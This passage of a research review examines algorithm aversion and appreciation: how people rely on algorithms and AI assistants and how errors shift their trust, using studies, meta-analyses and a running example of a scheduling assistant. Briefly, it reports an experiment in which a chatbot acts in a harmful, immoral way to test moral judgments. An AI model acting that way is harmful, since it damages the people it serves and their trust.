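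Two of the four practice groups saw only their own results, so watching an algorithm make mistakes may not have caused the drop after practice. People may become more attached to their own forecasts once they have some experience with the task. This probably doesn't explain the original result, because practice alone had no such effect in the 2015 airline task. But when reliance on an algorithm is measured against the user's own judgment, it can fall for several reasons.

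In a study by Gill and colleagues, participants played many rounds of rock-paper-scissors with advice from an algorithm that looked for patterns in the opponent's moves. They often underused the advice, particularly after early errors, and used it more after early successes. No one received advice from a human, so this experiment also does not establish whether participants would have relied more on a human adviser with the same early record.

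*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), a preregistered study, also found no aversion, but it tested a different question. Participants judged whether five answers to economic questions were correct, after being told that the answers came from human economists or from AI chatbots. They did not systematically favour the human answers. This is evidence against the broad kind of aversion, since participants were not reacting to a failure they had just seen. *Investor Confidence in Robo Advice* (Birk and Laudi, 2024) is a registered experiment closer to the narrow question. It varies whether an investor's adviser is a human or an algorithm, measures the investor's beliefs about the adviser's quality, and then offers the chance to switch. The registration contains predictions but no results.

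### Which features separate the results

The main experiments differ in what people could use instead of the algorithm, how many decisions they made and how clearly they could recognise a mistake.

| Experiment | Human alternative | Decisions about reliance | Feedback | Faster loss for the algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, Studies 1, 3a and 3b | Participant's own forecasts | One | Clear | Yes |
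| Dietvorst and colleagues, Study 4 | Another participant | One | Clear | Yes, but by less than in Study 1 |
| Prahl and Van Swol | Human expert | Repeated | Clear | Yes |
| Leffrang and colleagues | Human expert | Repeated | Clear | Not detected, small sample |
| Germann and Merkle | Fund manager | Repeated | Noisy | No |
| Fenneman and colleagues | Fund manager | Repeated | Noisy | No, on average |

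Using the participant's own judgment as the alternative may exaggerate the difference, but cannot fully explain it. Prahl and Van Swol found that reliance on an algorithm fell faster than reliance on an expert, and Study 4 of the 2015 paper found the same when the alternative was a stranger.

The number of decisions matters mainly because it affects when researchers measure reliance. A single bet placed right after the errors measures it when people are most doubtful. With repeated decisions, people can leave the algorithm for a few rounds and come back, as in the dip that Merkle describes, and an average over all the rounds may hide this. Filiz and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, found that aversion declined over 40 rounds of share-price forecasts, even though the alternative was the participant's own judgment and the algorithm was wrong 30% of the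 time. But repeated decisions do not prevent a faster initial fall in reliance, since Prahl and Van Swol observed such a fall from one round to the next.

A difference in how clear the feedback was fits the pattern best. The faster falls in the table all come from tasks in which people could compare a forecast with the right answer, while both experiments with fund managers used returns that mixed skill with luck. When an algorithm's bad result might be bad luck, people have less reason to treat it as a defect. Noisy results may also distract people from the adviser. In three experiments with 1,176 participants, Merkle (2025), in *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, found that people followed investment recommendations from ChatGPT more often than those from a financial professional. Seeing intermediate investment results weakened this preference. Merkle attributes this to the results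 distracting people from the quality of the recommendations.

Clear feedback is still a tentative explanation. None of the experiments in the table varied only the clarity of feedback, and the fund-manager studies also differ from the others in their tasks and in what they measured. Nor does clear feedback easily explain the faster fall that Chacon and co-authors found in financial forecasting, where forecasts often miss through bad luck. The evidence supports a faster loss in some settings, most plausibly straight after an obvious mistake, but not as a general rule.

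After losing the client call, the manager does not need 25 rounds of results to see that moving the meeting was wrong. In that respect she is closer to Prahl and Van Swol's participants than to the investors. She may well lose confidence in the assistant faster than she would in a secretary who had made the same mistake.

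## Algorithm appreciation and what it does and does not contradict

People can prefer an algorithm to a human at first and still lose confidence in it after an obvious mistake. Logg and colleagues named the initial preference algorithm appreciation. People show it when they give more weight to the same advice if they think it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. Antoniou describes appreciation as the opposite of aversion, which is true of aversion in the broad sense. But someone can show appreciation and the narrow kind of aversion at once, like Ben in the earlier example of the two weather forecasters.

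### The same advice under two labels

In Experiment 1A of the 2019 paper, 202 participants did the task described earlier, guessing a person's weight from a photograph, and received advice of 163 pounds. Some read that 163 was the average guess of participants in a past experiment, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from such guesses. Both descriptions were true, because averaging is a simple algorithm. The advice was also very accurate, since the person weighed 164 pounds.

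Experiments 1B and 1C used more subjective tasks, where one might expect people to trust an algorithm less. In 1B, participants forecast where ten songs would rank on the Billboard "Hot 100" chart. In 1C, they read a description of a man or woman and predicted how that person would rate a potential date for looks, humour and company. The advice was again an average of earlier participants' answers. In two further experiments, participants again made estimates from photographs.

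| Experiment | Participants | Task | Weight on advice from "algorithm" | Weight on advice from human(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 202 | Person's weight | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 1B | 215 | Song rankings | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 1C | 286 | Romantic attraction | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 2 (one adviser each) | 102 | Person's weight | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Follow-up | 671 | Visual estimate | 0.34 | 0.24 |

At the average weights people gave the advice in Experiment 1A, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would raise the guess by 9 pounds after the algorithm's advice and by 6 after the earlier participants' advice. The algorithm label also made people more confident. Their estimate of the chance that they were within 10 pounds of the truth rose by 8.6 percentage points after the algorithm's advice and by 4.5 after the human advice. Older participants relied on the algorithm as much as younger ones did.

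Specialists did not expect these results. In Experiment 1D, Logg and colleagues showed the materials for the attraction task to 119 researchers, recruited mainly through the mailing list of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making, and offered them better odds of a $100 prize for accurate predictions. On average, the researchers predicted that participants would give human advice 0.14 more weight than algorithmic advice. Participants actually gave algorithmic advice more weight, by nearly as much. Senior researchers' predictions were no more accurate than those of graduate students.

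Each participant had seen only one adviser, and might have preferred the human if able to compare the two. Experiment 2 therefore gave another 52 people a choice between advice from an algorithm and advice from another participant, and 39 (75%) chose the algorithm.

Some of the labels changed more than whether the advice came from a person or an algorithm. An unexplained "algorithm" might draw on far more data than the single participant offered in Experiment 2, so choosing it could be sensible. Experiment 1A is the cleanest test because both labels attributed the number to earlier participants' guesses. Appreciation was no weaker in that experiment.

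Appreciation also does not mean that people rely on algorithms enough. In the follow-up experiment, participants learned that the human advice was one person's guess and that the algorithm's advice drew on guesses from 314 people. To be accurate, they should have moved about halfway towards the person's guess and all the way towards the algorithm's. They moved 24% of the way towards the person's and 34% towards the algorithm's, so they gave the algorithm more weight but underused it by much more than they underused the person's advice.

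### Betting against oneself, and the national security experts

Experiment 3 reused only the control condition of the 2015 study's airline-passenger task, in which nobody had seen any forecasts. The 403 participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own.

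The share seems to have fallen because participants were more confident in themselves than in a fellow participant (2.86 against 2.53). They rated their confidence in the algorithm almost the same in both groups (3.80 and 3.72).

In Experiment 4, Logg and colleagues compared 301 people from Mechanical Turk with 70 US national security professionals, most of them government employees or contractors, who made forecasts at work more often than the online participants did. Everyone estimated a person's weight from a photograph and the probabilities of three events: Tesla delivering more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, a Western government imposing sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage that year, and Britain formally starting to leave the EU before July 2017. The online participants gave more weight to the algorithm than to human advice. The professionals gave little weight to either,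 less than the 30% usual in research on advice.

The paper concludes that ignoring the algorithm made the professionals less accurate. The professionals and the online participants forecast about equally well with human advice, but the online participants did better with algorithmic advice. This conclusion rests on three forecasts, and the advice for one of them was badly wrong. The advice put the chance of cyber sanctions at 12%, and the sanctions came two days before the deadline. The researchers used the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a completely wrong one. The advice scored 0.08, 1.55 and 0.42 on the three questions. Its average of 0.68 was worse than the 0.50 someone would have scored by answering 50% every time. The experiment is better evidence that these professionals resisted advice than that resisting it was a mistake. It also doesn't show that they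 were averse to algorithms in particular, since they discounted human advice too.

### Why the 2015 result still stands

None of these participants saw how the algorithm had performed before deciding how far to rely on it. Logg and colleagues make this point and regard their results as consistent with the 2015 experiments, whose control groups also chose the model at least as often as the human. The papers differ mostly in when they measure reliance, since appreciation refers to people's initial reliance on an algorithm and aversion, in the narrow sense, refers to how much that reliance falls after they see it err.

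Testing algorithm aversion in the narrow sense requires four measurements, two taken before people see an error and two after. The 2019 experiments include only the first two, so they cannot contradict the 2015 account. They do contradict the more general claim that people distrust algorithms from the start, at least for laypeople making numerical estimates.

Which of the two findings matters more depends on whether people can see the algorithm's errors. Logg and colleagues note that forecasters of climate change or wars may wait years to learn whether they were right, and that an employer never learns how a rejected candidate would have performed. In such cases, people may keep relying on an algorithm as much as they did at first. By contrast, the manager learned of her assistant's mistake within days, when the client missed the call.

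### Tasks on which people prefer a human

People do not always favour the algorithm at the outset. In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, Castelo, Lehmann and Bos (2019) found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective, meaning open to interpretation and dependent on opinion or intuition. Their evidence comes from four online laboratory studies with over 1,400 participants and two field studies with over 56,000.

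Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020), a summary of the research, describes the two field studies, which used Facebook advertisements. In one, the researchers advertised either dating advice or financial advice, from either a human or an algorithm. People clicked on the dating advertisement more often when the advice came from a human, but the source made no difference for financial advice. In the other study, both advertisements offered dating advice from an algorithm, and one added that objective, quantifiable data are the best way to choose a partner. That version drew more clicks, so how subjective a task seems depends partly on its description.

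Castelo, Bos and Lehmann argue in *Let the Machine Decide* that people think machines are capable of logic but not emotion or intuition, and so expect them to do badly at tasks that humans approach with feeling.

Facebook users showed aversion to algorithms for dating, while participants in Experiment 1C of the 2019 paper showed appreciation, but the tasks differed in an important way. The Facebook users were deciding whether to seek advice on their own love lives, whereas the participants in Experiment 1C were guessing how one stranger would rate another.

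In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer an account that fits this difference. They propose that people prefer AI to a human only if they think the AI is more capable and the task does not call for personal treatment. They tested this with a meta-analysis of 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Coders rated how capable AI seemed at each task compared with humans and how much the task needed personalization.

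The results are in Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Positive values mean a preference for AI. For tasks where AI seemed more capable and personalization seemed unnecessary, d was 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). For all other tasks, it was −0.50 (95% confidence interval −0.63 to −0.37).

MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports that people tend to prefer AI for forecasting a product's sales or dating a painting. They are reluctant to use it for diagnosing skin cancer, even where it matches or outperforms doctors, because they want someone to consider their individual case. People can also disagree about how personal a task is. A recruiter may think of ranking job applications as impersonal, while the applicants think of it as very personal.

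The preference for humans seems about as strong when AI fails one condition as when it fails both. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* repeats the analysis without eight outliers and reports a d of −0.43 when only the need for personalization counted against AI, −0.47 when only capability did, and −0.36 when both did. This suggests that making an assistant more capable would not be enough to win over people who want personal treatment. But the task ratings came from coders, not participants, so the analysis shows which kinds of task go with a preference for humans but not what any participant was thinking.

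The manager's calendar probably includes both kinds of task. Spotting that two appointments are too close together is arithmetic, and she may well think software does it better than a secretary. Deciding which client will not mind rescheduling requires knowing her and her clients.

### How large the average preference is

The other large meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), combined 440 results from 76,142 participants and found a small average preference for humans (d = −0.21). If ratings are normally distributed, a randomly chosen rating of a human would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of AI about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no preference.

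Individual results vary so much that this average is a poor guide to any one of them. According to the paper's online results tables, *Descriptive Statistics*, the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from −1.20 to 0.78. If true effects are normally distributed with the spread the tables report, about a third of them favour AI. Neither appreciation nor strong aversion would therefore be an unusual finding.

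Several features of the studies account for part of the variation:

| Feature | Average d |
|---|---|
| AI described as a robot | −0.83 |
| AI described as an algorithm | −0.24 |
| AI described as an assistant | −0.22 |
| Transportation | −0.80 |
| Legal and public safety | −0.45 |
| Operations and management | −0.12 |
| AI with extensive autonomy | −0.28 |
| AI with limited autonomy | −0.05 |
| Compared with a human expert | −0.27 |
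| Compared with a human non-expert | 0.01 |

The last two rows help explain why Logg and colleagues found appreciation when many others found aversion. About four-fifths of the results in the meta-analysis compare AI with a human expert, such as a doctor, and the aversion comes from those comparisons. In the 2019 experiments, the human advice came mostly from ordinary participants. Even so, the effect in favor of algorithms was about 0.4 in the attraction task and both weight-estimation tasks, while the average for comparisons with non-experts is close to zero.

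The type of task mattered less than the findings of Castelo and colleagues suggest. The average was −0.19 for objective tasks and −0.26 for subjective ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The two meta-analyses disagree on robots. Zehnle and colleagues found the strongest aversion to AI described as a robot, whereas Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation for physical robots than for algorithms. Only 13 of the 440 results in the tables concern robots and only 7 concern transportation, so a few more studies could shift both averages considerably.

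Aversion has weakened over time. The average was −0.42 for studies published from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 for those published from 2020 to 2023. In the later period, judgments of how well AI performs were neutral (0.02), but people still favoured humans on measures of behaviour (−0.19) and feeling (−0.17). People apparently came to think AI was as competent as humans before they became equally willing to use it.

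### What an average preference leaves open

Average preferences can help predict whether someone will try an algorithm at all. They suggest, for example, that people will delegate office work more readily than legal decisions, and will resist an assistant with limited autonomy less than one that acts freely.

People's average preference between an algorithm and a human cannot predict what they will do after an error. Suppose one group rates the algorithm at 60 and the human at 70 before an error, then 50 and 60 afterwards. Another group rates them at 75 and 70 before, then 35 and 60 afterwards. The human's rating falls by 10 points in both groups, but the algorithm's falls by 10 in the first and 40 in the second. Averaged over both occasions, both groups prefer the human by 10 points, so a meta-analyst who had only those averages could not tell the groups apart.

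The published averages combine such cases. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* lists both the 2015 and the 2019 papers among its data sources. Neither meta-analysis reports separate results for participants who had and had not watched the AI make a mistake. *Descriptive Statistics* reports separate results for AI that performed worse than the human (−0.53), equally well (−0.23) or better (−0.11), but people can learn about relative performance from a description without seeing an error.

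The studies also differ from everyday use of an AI assistant. Only about one result in eight comes from a study that gave participants a real incentive to act on their preference, and one in twenty from a field setting. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) notes that earlier research on advice used fixed formats, such as a single cue or a static explanation, and did not establish how people adjust their trust over repeated, natural conversations.

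### Low expectations or dislike

People may avoid an algorithm because they think it does worse work or because they dislike choosing it, whatever the quality of its work. Antoniou separates these two reasons in a formal model of someone judging a piece of work. In simplified notation:

aversion = w × (expected human ability − expected algorithm ability) + (dislike of choosing the algorithm − dislike of choosing the human)

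A negative result means appreciation. The weight w, between 0 and 1, measures how much the person relies on expectations about the source rather than on the work itself. It is high when quality is hard to see and approaches 0 when quality is obvious.

A person might expect humans to score 60 and algorithms 75, and dislike choosing an algorithm by the equivalent of 3 points. If the work is hard to judge and w is 0.8, the result is 0.8 × (60 − 75) + 3 = −9, which is appreciation. If the work is easy to judge and w is 0.1, the result is 0.1 × (60 − 75) + 3 = 1.5, which is mild aversion. The same person would therefore favour the algorithm while quality was uncertain, but favour the human once both had visibly done equally good work.

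Under the model, aversion that comes from low expectations should shrink as quality becomes easier to judge, while aversion from dislike should stay the same. Antoniou's experiment, described earlier, in which people judged five answers to economic questions, was designed to test this. It ran online in March 2025 with 349 people in the UK, who earned 50p for each accurate judgment. Some judged answers to objective questions with a clear mathematical solution, and others judged answers to more subjective questions about policy. A control group was not told where the answers came from.

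Each participant's score was the number of answers judged correct minus the number judged incorrect, so it could range from −5 to 5. On the subjective questions, answers attributed to humans scored 0.26 higher on average, and on the objective questions, those attributed to AI scored 0.12 higher. Neither difference was statistically significant. Because the experiment found no clear aversion, it could not show whether aversion is caused by low expectations or dislike.

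The experiment was also too small to rule out aversion. Antoniou estimates that it had only about a 52% chance of detecting a small-to-moderate difference on the subjective questions, and suggests that aversion may matter more when people delegate a decision and may regret it, which is closer to the manager's situation.

### Does a high starting point make the fall larger?

If people expect more of algorithms than of humans, an algorithm's error might disappoint them more than a human's, and researchers often assume that it does. For instance, *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* states that high expectations make trust fall more steeply after a machine's failure than after a human's.

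Simple arithmetic gives the idea some support. Suppose one person expects an assistant to get 90% of tasks right and another expects 70%. Both then see it get 60% right and revise their estimates to halfway between what they expected and what they saw. The first person's estimate drops 15 points to 75%, and the second's drops 5 points to 65%. The first person loses more confidence but still has more left, so a larger drop need not mean less reliance afterwards.

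The direct evidence is less favourable. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* traces the idea to earlier research in which people who saw automation as infallible lost more trust after errors. In *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*, Huber, Lee and colleagues (2015) split that view into high expectations of automation's performance and all-or-none thinking, the belief that automation either works perfectly or not at all. They measured each with a questionnaire. In two studies, participants used imperfect automated aids and reported their trust. Those who thought in all-or-none terms lost more trust after errors, but those with high expectations did not.

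Comparisons between human and AI advisers support the same conclusion. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022) reports three experiments, on tasks that included assessing loans and reading X-rays, in which people trusted human support more than technical support. *Imperfect Automation Schema* (Rieger, Manzey and colleagues) reports that a failure lowers trust in human experts and in AI in the same pattern, with trust in AI lower throughout. If higher initial trust led to a larger fall, trust in the experts should have dropped further than trust in AI.

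The name of a system can also change how people react to its failures. Candrian and Scherer's *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures* (2023) reports three studies in which people responded more favourably to a failing system described as "AI" than to one described as "algorithmic". People tend to regard AI as the more complex of the two, so the more impressive label drew the milder reaction.

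These results make it unlikely that appreciation alone causes a steep fall in trust, although most of them concern reported trust rather than later delegation. The manager's early enthusiasm for her assistant is therefore a poor guide to how she will react to the lost client call. She is more likely to lose a lot of trust in it if she thinks of software as either working or broken.

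## Why an algorithm's error can weigh more than a human's

Sunstein and Gaffe list "asymmetrical forgiveness", a stronger negative reaction to an algorithm's error than to a human's, among five causes of algorithm aversion. The phrase describes what Prahl and Van Swol observed but doesn't explain it. Researchers have proposed several explanations. People may expect machines to be nearly perfect, or believe that machines cannot learn from their mistakes. They may want a chance at a near-perfect answer, which an erratic human seems more likely to give. Or they may blame whichever option is less usual, which has often been the algorithm. The remedy depends on the explanation. For example, more modest promises would help if inflated expectations were the problem, but would do little for someone who thinks the algorithm will keep repeating its mistakes.

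### Expecting machines to be nearly perfect

Psychologists call the expectation that machines will work perfectly the "perfect automation schema". According to Rieger and colleagues' description of this idea, people initially trust a machine more than a person, but after a failure they trust the machine less than the person.

Few people seem to expect algorithms to be perfect. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* (Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner, 2021) reports a survey of 3,086 people, representative of adults in Germany. Interviewers asked how many mistakes per 100 cases an algorithm would make in each of four tasks: scoring credit, predicting whether offenders would reoffend, judging whether job applicants were suitable, and judging whether people lived healthily. For every task except credit scoring, they asked half the respondents about human experts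 instead.

On average, respondents expected algorithms to get about one case in four wrong, and they expected about as many mistakes from the experts. Only a few expected algorithms to make no mistakes. But they overrated some algorithms. For example, 61% of respondents overestimated the accuracy of COMPAS, a program used in the US to predict reoffending. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, COMPAS scores 0.68. Respondents' estimates implied an average of 0.75, which is still far from perfect.

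People may well expect an error and still object when it happens, since respondents would tolerate mistakes in only 5% to 7% of cases. But this strictness can't explain why an algorithm's error would weigh more than a human's, because respondents were about as strict with human experts. The differences were small and depended on age. People over 29 would accept one or two more mistakes per 100 from a human than from an algorithm, while younger people would accept about four fewer from a human.

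Survey respondents were asked about mistakes in the abstract, whereas the three experiments by Rieger and colleagues mentioned earlier tested what happens when people see one. Half of the participants saw one obviously wrong recommendation from a human expert, an AI or a conventional decision-support program, and the others saw only correct ones. In the loan and X-ray experiments, the mistake did not reduce trust in the machines more than trust in the human. Participants also did not think their advisers were flawless. In the X-ray experiment, they estimated the advisers' reliability at 77% on average, although the advisers were right at least 90% of the time.

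Some earlier experiments supported the perfect automation schema, the idea that people expect machines to be perfect. But Rieger, Kugler and colleagues point out that those experiments did not present the human advisers as experts, so participants may have expected the machine only to beat an amateur. In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, they therefore compared an AI with both an expert and a novice on a simulated X-ray task. Participants received perfect advice, then imperfect advice, then perfect advice again. They trusted the AI more than the novice, but forgave all three advisers about equally.

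High expectations are therefore a weak general explanation. They may matter more for people who think automation either works or doesn't, since the questionnaire studies described earlier found that those people lost more trust after errors.

### Believing that algorithms cannot learn from mistakes

A mistake matters more if it is likely to happen again. Suppose a human and an algorithm each get 20 of 100 forecasts wrong. Someone might expect the human to learn from this and get only 10 of the next 100 wrong, but expect the algorithm to get another 20 wrong. That person has good reason to choose the human, even though the two records so far are identical.

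Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 experiments thought humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Their view was reasonable, because a fixed formula keeps making the same kinds of error until somebody changes it.

In seven preregistered studies of various prediction tasks, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022, *How to overcome algorithm aversion*) found that people tended to avoid algorithmic advice because they assumed that algorithms, unlike humans, could not learn from their mistakes. When the researchers showed people that an algorithm could learn, they trusted it more and were more willing to choose it.

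The researchers supported this explanation with mediation analysis and by changing what participants believed about the algorithm's ability to learn. The second method is more convincing because, if changing the belief changes people's choices, the belief must have some influence on those choices.

Labelling an algorithm as "learning" can have a similar effect. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five studies in which 1,167 participants, paid according to their performance, could use an algorithm for a financial or healthcare task. They used it more when it had this label, which signalled that its predictions became more precise over time.

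However, people who rely more on an algorithm labeled "learning" may not be more forgiving of its errors. They may take the label as a sign that the algorithm is more advanced and use it more from the start, yet lose just as much confidence in it after an error.

The evidence is still better than that for the perfect automation schema, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and people's choices changed with it. It also suggests a practical remedy, provided the algorithm actually improves.

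### Hoping for a near-perfect answer

People may also choose a human because they care more about being exactly right than about keeping the average error low. In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (2020), Dietvorst and Bharti proposed that people have diminishing sensitivity to error, so each additional unit of error bothers them less than the one before. The difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 seems larger than the difference between forecasts that are off by 10 and 12.

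People can prefer a less accurate forecaster if each additional unit of error bothers them less than the one before. Suppose an algorithm is always off by 4, while a human is exactly right half the time and off by 10 the other half. The average error is 4 for the algorithm and 5 for the human. Suppose also that a person's dissatisfaction equals the square root of the error. The algorithm causes 2 units of dissatisfaction every time. The human causes 0 half the time and about 3.2 the other half, for an average of about 1.6, so this person would prefer the human.

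In nine studies with 4,820 participants, Dietvorst and Bharti found that people preferred the more variable of two methods when everything else was equal, and favoured methods that seemed more likely to give a near-perfect answer. People were also less likely to use the best possible algorithm when outcomes were harder to predict, where even the best algorithm is rarely exactly right. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, which describes the experiments, reports that people still preferred their own forecasts when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average, thinking their own had a better chance of being perfect.

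*Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) explored the limits of people's preference for perfect answers in 16 further studies. In one, 502 people watched two models make nine practice predictions and then chose one to determine their bonus. One model was exactly right six times but was off by 3, 7 and 11 on the other three. The other was never exactly right but avoided the largest errors. The bonus fell by a cent for each unit of squared error, so participants would earn about $1.01 on average with the first model and about $1.07 with the second. Even so, 87% chose the first.

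In another study, 504 participants chose between two models with the same expected bonus. One was right twice in ten predictions but off by 4 or 8 on the rest, and the other was always off by 1. The second model was never right, but 92% of participants chose it. The square-root rule predicts the same choice. Over ten predictions, the first model causes 4 × √4 + 4 × √8, or about 19 units of dissatisfaction, and the second causes 10. Most people, then, will give up some average accuracy for a better chance of being right, but not if it means ignoring large errors.

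All the models in these two studies were machines, so the results show which pattern of errors people like, regardless of who makes them. This helps explain why someone might prefer a human forecaster in an unpredictable field such as investment, but it explains less well why people react more strongly to an algorithm's error than to the same error by a human. Watching an algorithm might make it less attractive by teaching people how seldom it is exactly right, but in the 2015 airline task, many people bet on themselves even though they thought the model was more likely to be exactly right.

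### Blaming the less usual option

In most of the settings researchers have studied, the human was the usual choice and the algorithm the unusual one, though the experiments so far treat the difference between human and algorithm as what matters. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, propose that people are partly reacting to how usual the choice is. When an unusual option fails, choosing it seems like an unnecessary risk, while choosing the usual option doesn't seem out of the ordinary even if it fails.

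To separate the two, Tariq and colleagues ran two studies with a total of 1,199 participants. In the first, 594 people read about a college that screened applications using either a human admissions officer or an algorithm. The researchers presented the college's method as the usual option by saying that the college had used it for ten years, 85% of the field used it and the system depended on it. Participants then read about a test in which either the human or the algorithm looked for 30 future dropouts among 100 old applications and missed 16. In the second study, 605 people read about a similar quality-control test at a factory, in which a human or an algorithm missed 12 of 30 faulty loudspeakers.

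At the end, participants recommended either a human or an algorithm for future use. The table shows how many recommended the option that had just made the mistakes.

| Usual option | Who made the mistakes | Still recommended, admissions | Still recommended, loudspeakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 55% | 48% |
| Human | Algorithm | 11% | 6% |
| Algorithm | Human | 18% | 7% |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 19% | 31% |

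When humans were the usual option, participants were far more forgiving of a human than of an algorithm. When algorithms were the usual option, the difference disappeared in the admissions study and reversed in the loudspeaker study. Averaging the rows gives a rough estimate of each factor's effect. In the admissions study, being the usual option raised the share of recommendations by 23 percentage points, and being human raised it by 21. In the loudspeaker study, the increases were 33 and 9 points.

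Tariq and colleagues conclude that making the algorithm the usual option can completely offset the bias against it. That is true when a familiar algorithm competes with an unfamiliar human, but familiarity protected algorithms less than it protected humans. When each was the usual option in its own workplace, the human still did better after the same mistakes, by 55% to 19% in the admissions study and 48% to 31% in the loudspeaker study.

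Participants who no longer preferred the human for the job still thought the algorithm's mistakes were somewhat worse. On a six-point scale combining seriousness and concern, participants in the admissions study rated the algorithm's mistakes 0.78 points worse than the human's when humans were the usual option, and 0.31 points worse when algorithms were. In the loudspeaker study, the gaps were 0.69 and 0.23.

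These results are tentative because the studies were not preregistered and participants read about invented organisations instead of dealing with mistakes that affected them. The description of the usual option also combined three things, including a claim that the system depended on it, which is a practical reason to keep it whatever people think of algorithms. Varying these separately would show whether familiarity alone is enough to shift recommendations. Even so, the large shifts in recommendations suggest that some of what researchers have called algorithm aversion is caution about anything new.

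### How distrust spreads to other tasks

An algorithm's error can also weigh more because people draw broader conclusions from it. If a secretary makes an arithmetic mistake, her manager will probably not start to doubt her tact. People know less about which abilities go together in an AI system, so they often fall back on what they know about humans.

People judge an algorithm's errors more harshly when the task seems easy. According to *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Papenmeier and colleagues found that people thought a predictive model was less accurate if it made errors on tasks described as "easy" than on tasks described as "difficult" or "impossible". Raux and Dreyfuss similarly found that an error on an easy task lowered people's estimates of accuracy more than an error on a hard one.

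This is a sensible way to judge a person, since someone who fails at simple addition will probably fail at algebra too. It can mislead people about AI, which may find different things difficult. Suppose a user thinks an assistant is equally likely to be competent or incompetent, and applies human standards of difficulty:

| Chance of failing | Competent assistant | Incompetent assistant |
|---|---|---|
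| Easy task | 1% | 20% |
| Hard task | 40% | 80% |

After seeing the assistant fail an easy task, the user should put the chance that it is competent at 1 / (1 + 20), or about 5%. After a failure on a hard task, the chance is 40 / (40 + 80), or about 33%. But suppose that how difficult humans find a task doesn't affect how often this assistant fails. A competent version fails 10% of both easy and hard tasks, and an incompetent version fails 40%. The correct figure after any failure is then 10 / (10 + 40), or 20%, so the user has judged the assistant too harshly for the easy failure and too leniently for the hard one.

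Raux and Dreyfuss also found such reactions in a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice. They compared equally unhelpful answers that differed in how closely they resembled what a person might have said. The less humanlike answers lowered trust more and made people less likely to keep using the AI. An error that looks unreasonable to a human can therefore reduce trust and use more than an understandable one, even if it is no better evidence of how good the system is.

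People generalise from successes too. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of people seeing what a language model got right or wrong and judging where else it might succeed. These judgments were consistent enough for software to predict, but they did not always match the models' real abilities.

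When the stakes were high, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to use them for. A model's good answers to difficult questions might lead people to trust it with questions that look easier to a human, some of which it gets wrong. Judging a system's other answers by the ones they have seen can therefore make people rely on it where they shouldn't, as well as abandon a useful system after one odd mistake.

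### How distrust spreads to other systems

Distrust can also spread from one algorithm to another. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni et al., 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies about government services. Learning that one algorithm had failed made participants doubt a different algorithm more than learning that one person had failed made them doubt another person. The researchers suggest that this happens because algorithms seem more alike than people do, so a fault in one is taken as evidence about the others.

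Manoli and colleagues found a similar difference for immoral behaviour, though only under some conditions. In the first experiment in *The AI Double Standard*, a chatbot or a human assistant did something that seemed harmful and immoral. Participants then thought worse of chatbots or human assistants in general, about equally in both cases. In the second experiment, the assistant had a name and was described simply as an AI or a human. Participants still thought worse of other AIs after the AI behaved badly, but no longer thought worse of other humans after the human did. Naming the assistant apparently made people see the human as an individual more than it did the AI.

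These experiments measured moral judgments, which may differ from willingness to delegate. Few users would call an assistant immoral for booking the wrong meeting. But the results suggest that a personal name is not enough to keep one AI's bad behaviour from affecting opinions of other AIs.

There is less evidence that distrust spreads from a human to an AI. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), participants evaluated a human technician, an AI and the two as a team. When the technician failed, participants trusted the technician less on all three measures, but their trust in the AI did not change significantly. The researchers did not test whether the effect on the technician was larger than the effect on the AI, so the result is only weak evidence of a difference.

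Judging one AI by another is sometimes reasonable. If a company gives every employee an assistant based on the same model with the same instructions, a fault that one employee finds may well affect everybody. Two human secretaries aren't linked in this way. Judging a second assistant by the first is much less reliable when the second runs on a different model or has to ask permission before it acts.

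### Which explanations fit today's assistants

Most of these experiments used algorithms that only produced a forecast or a recommendation. Some of the explanations are weaker, and others stronger, for an AI assistant that holds conversations, remembers corrections and has many users.

People who use an AI assistant every day see it make small mistakes, so they are probably not often surprised that it errs at all. The manager might still be surprised if it moved a client call without checking that the client was free. No competent secretary seems likely to do that, so she may take it as a sign that the assistant is careless in general. How hard the task is for a person probably affects her reaction more than any belief that machines are perfect.

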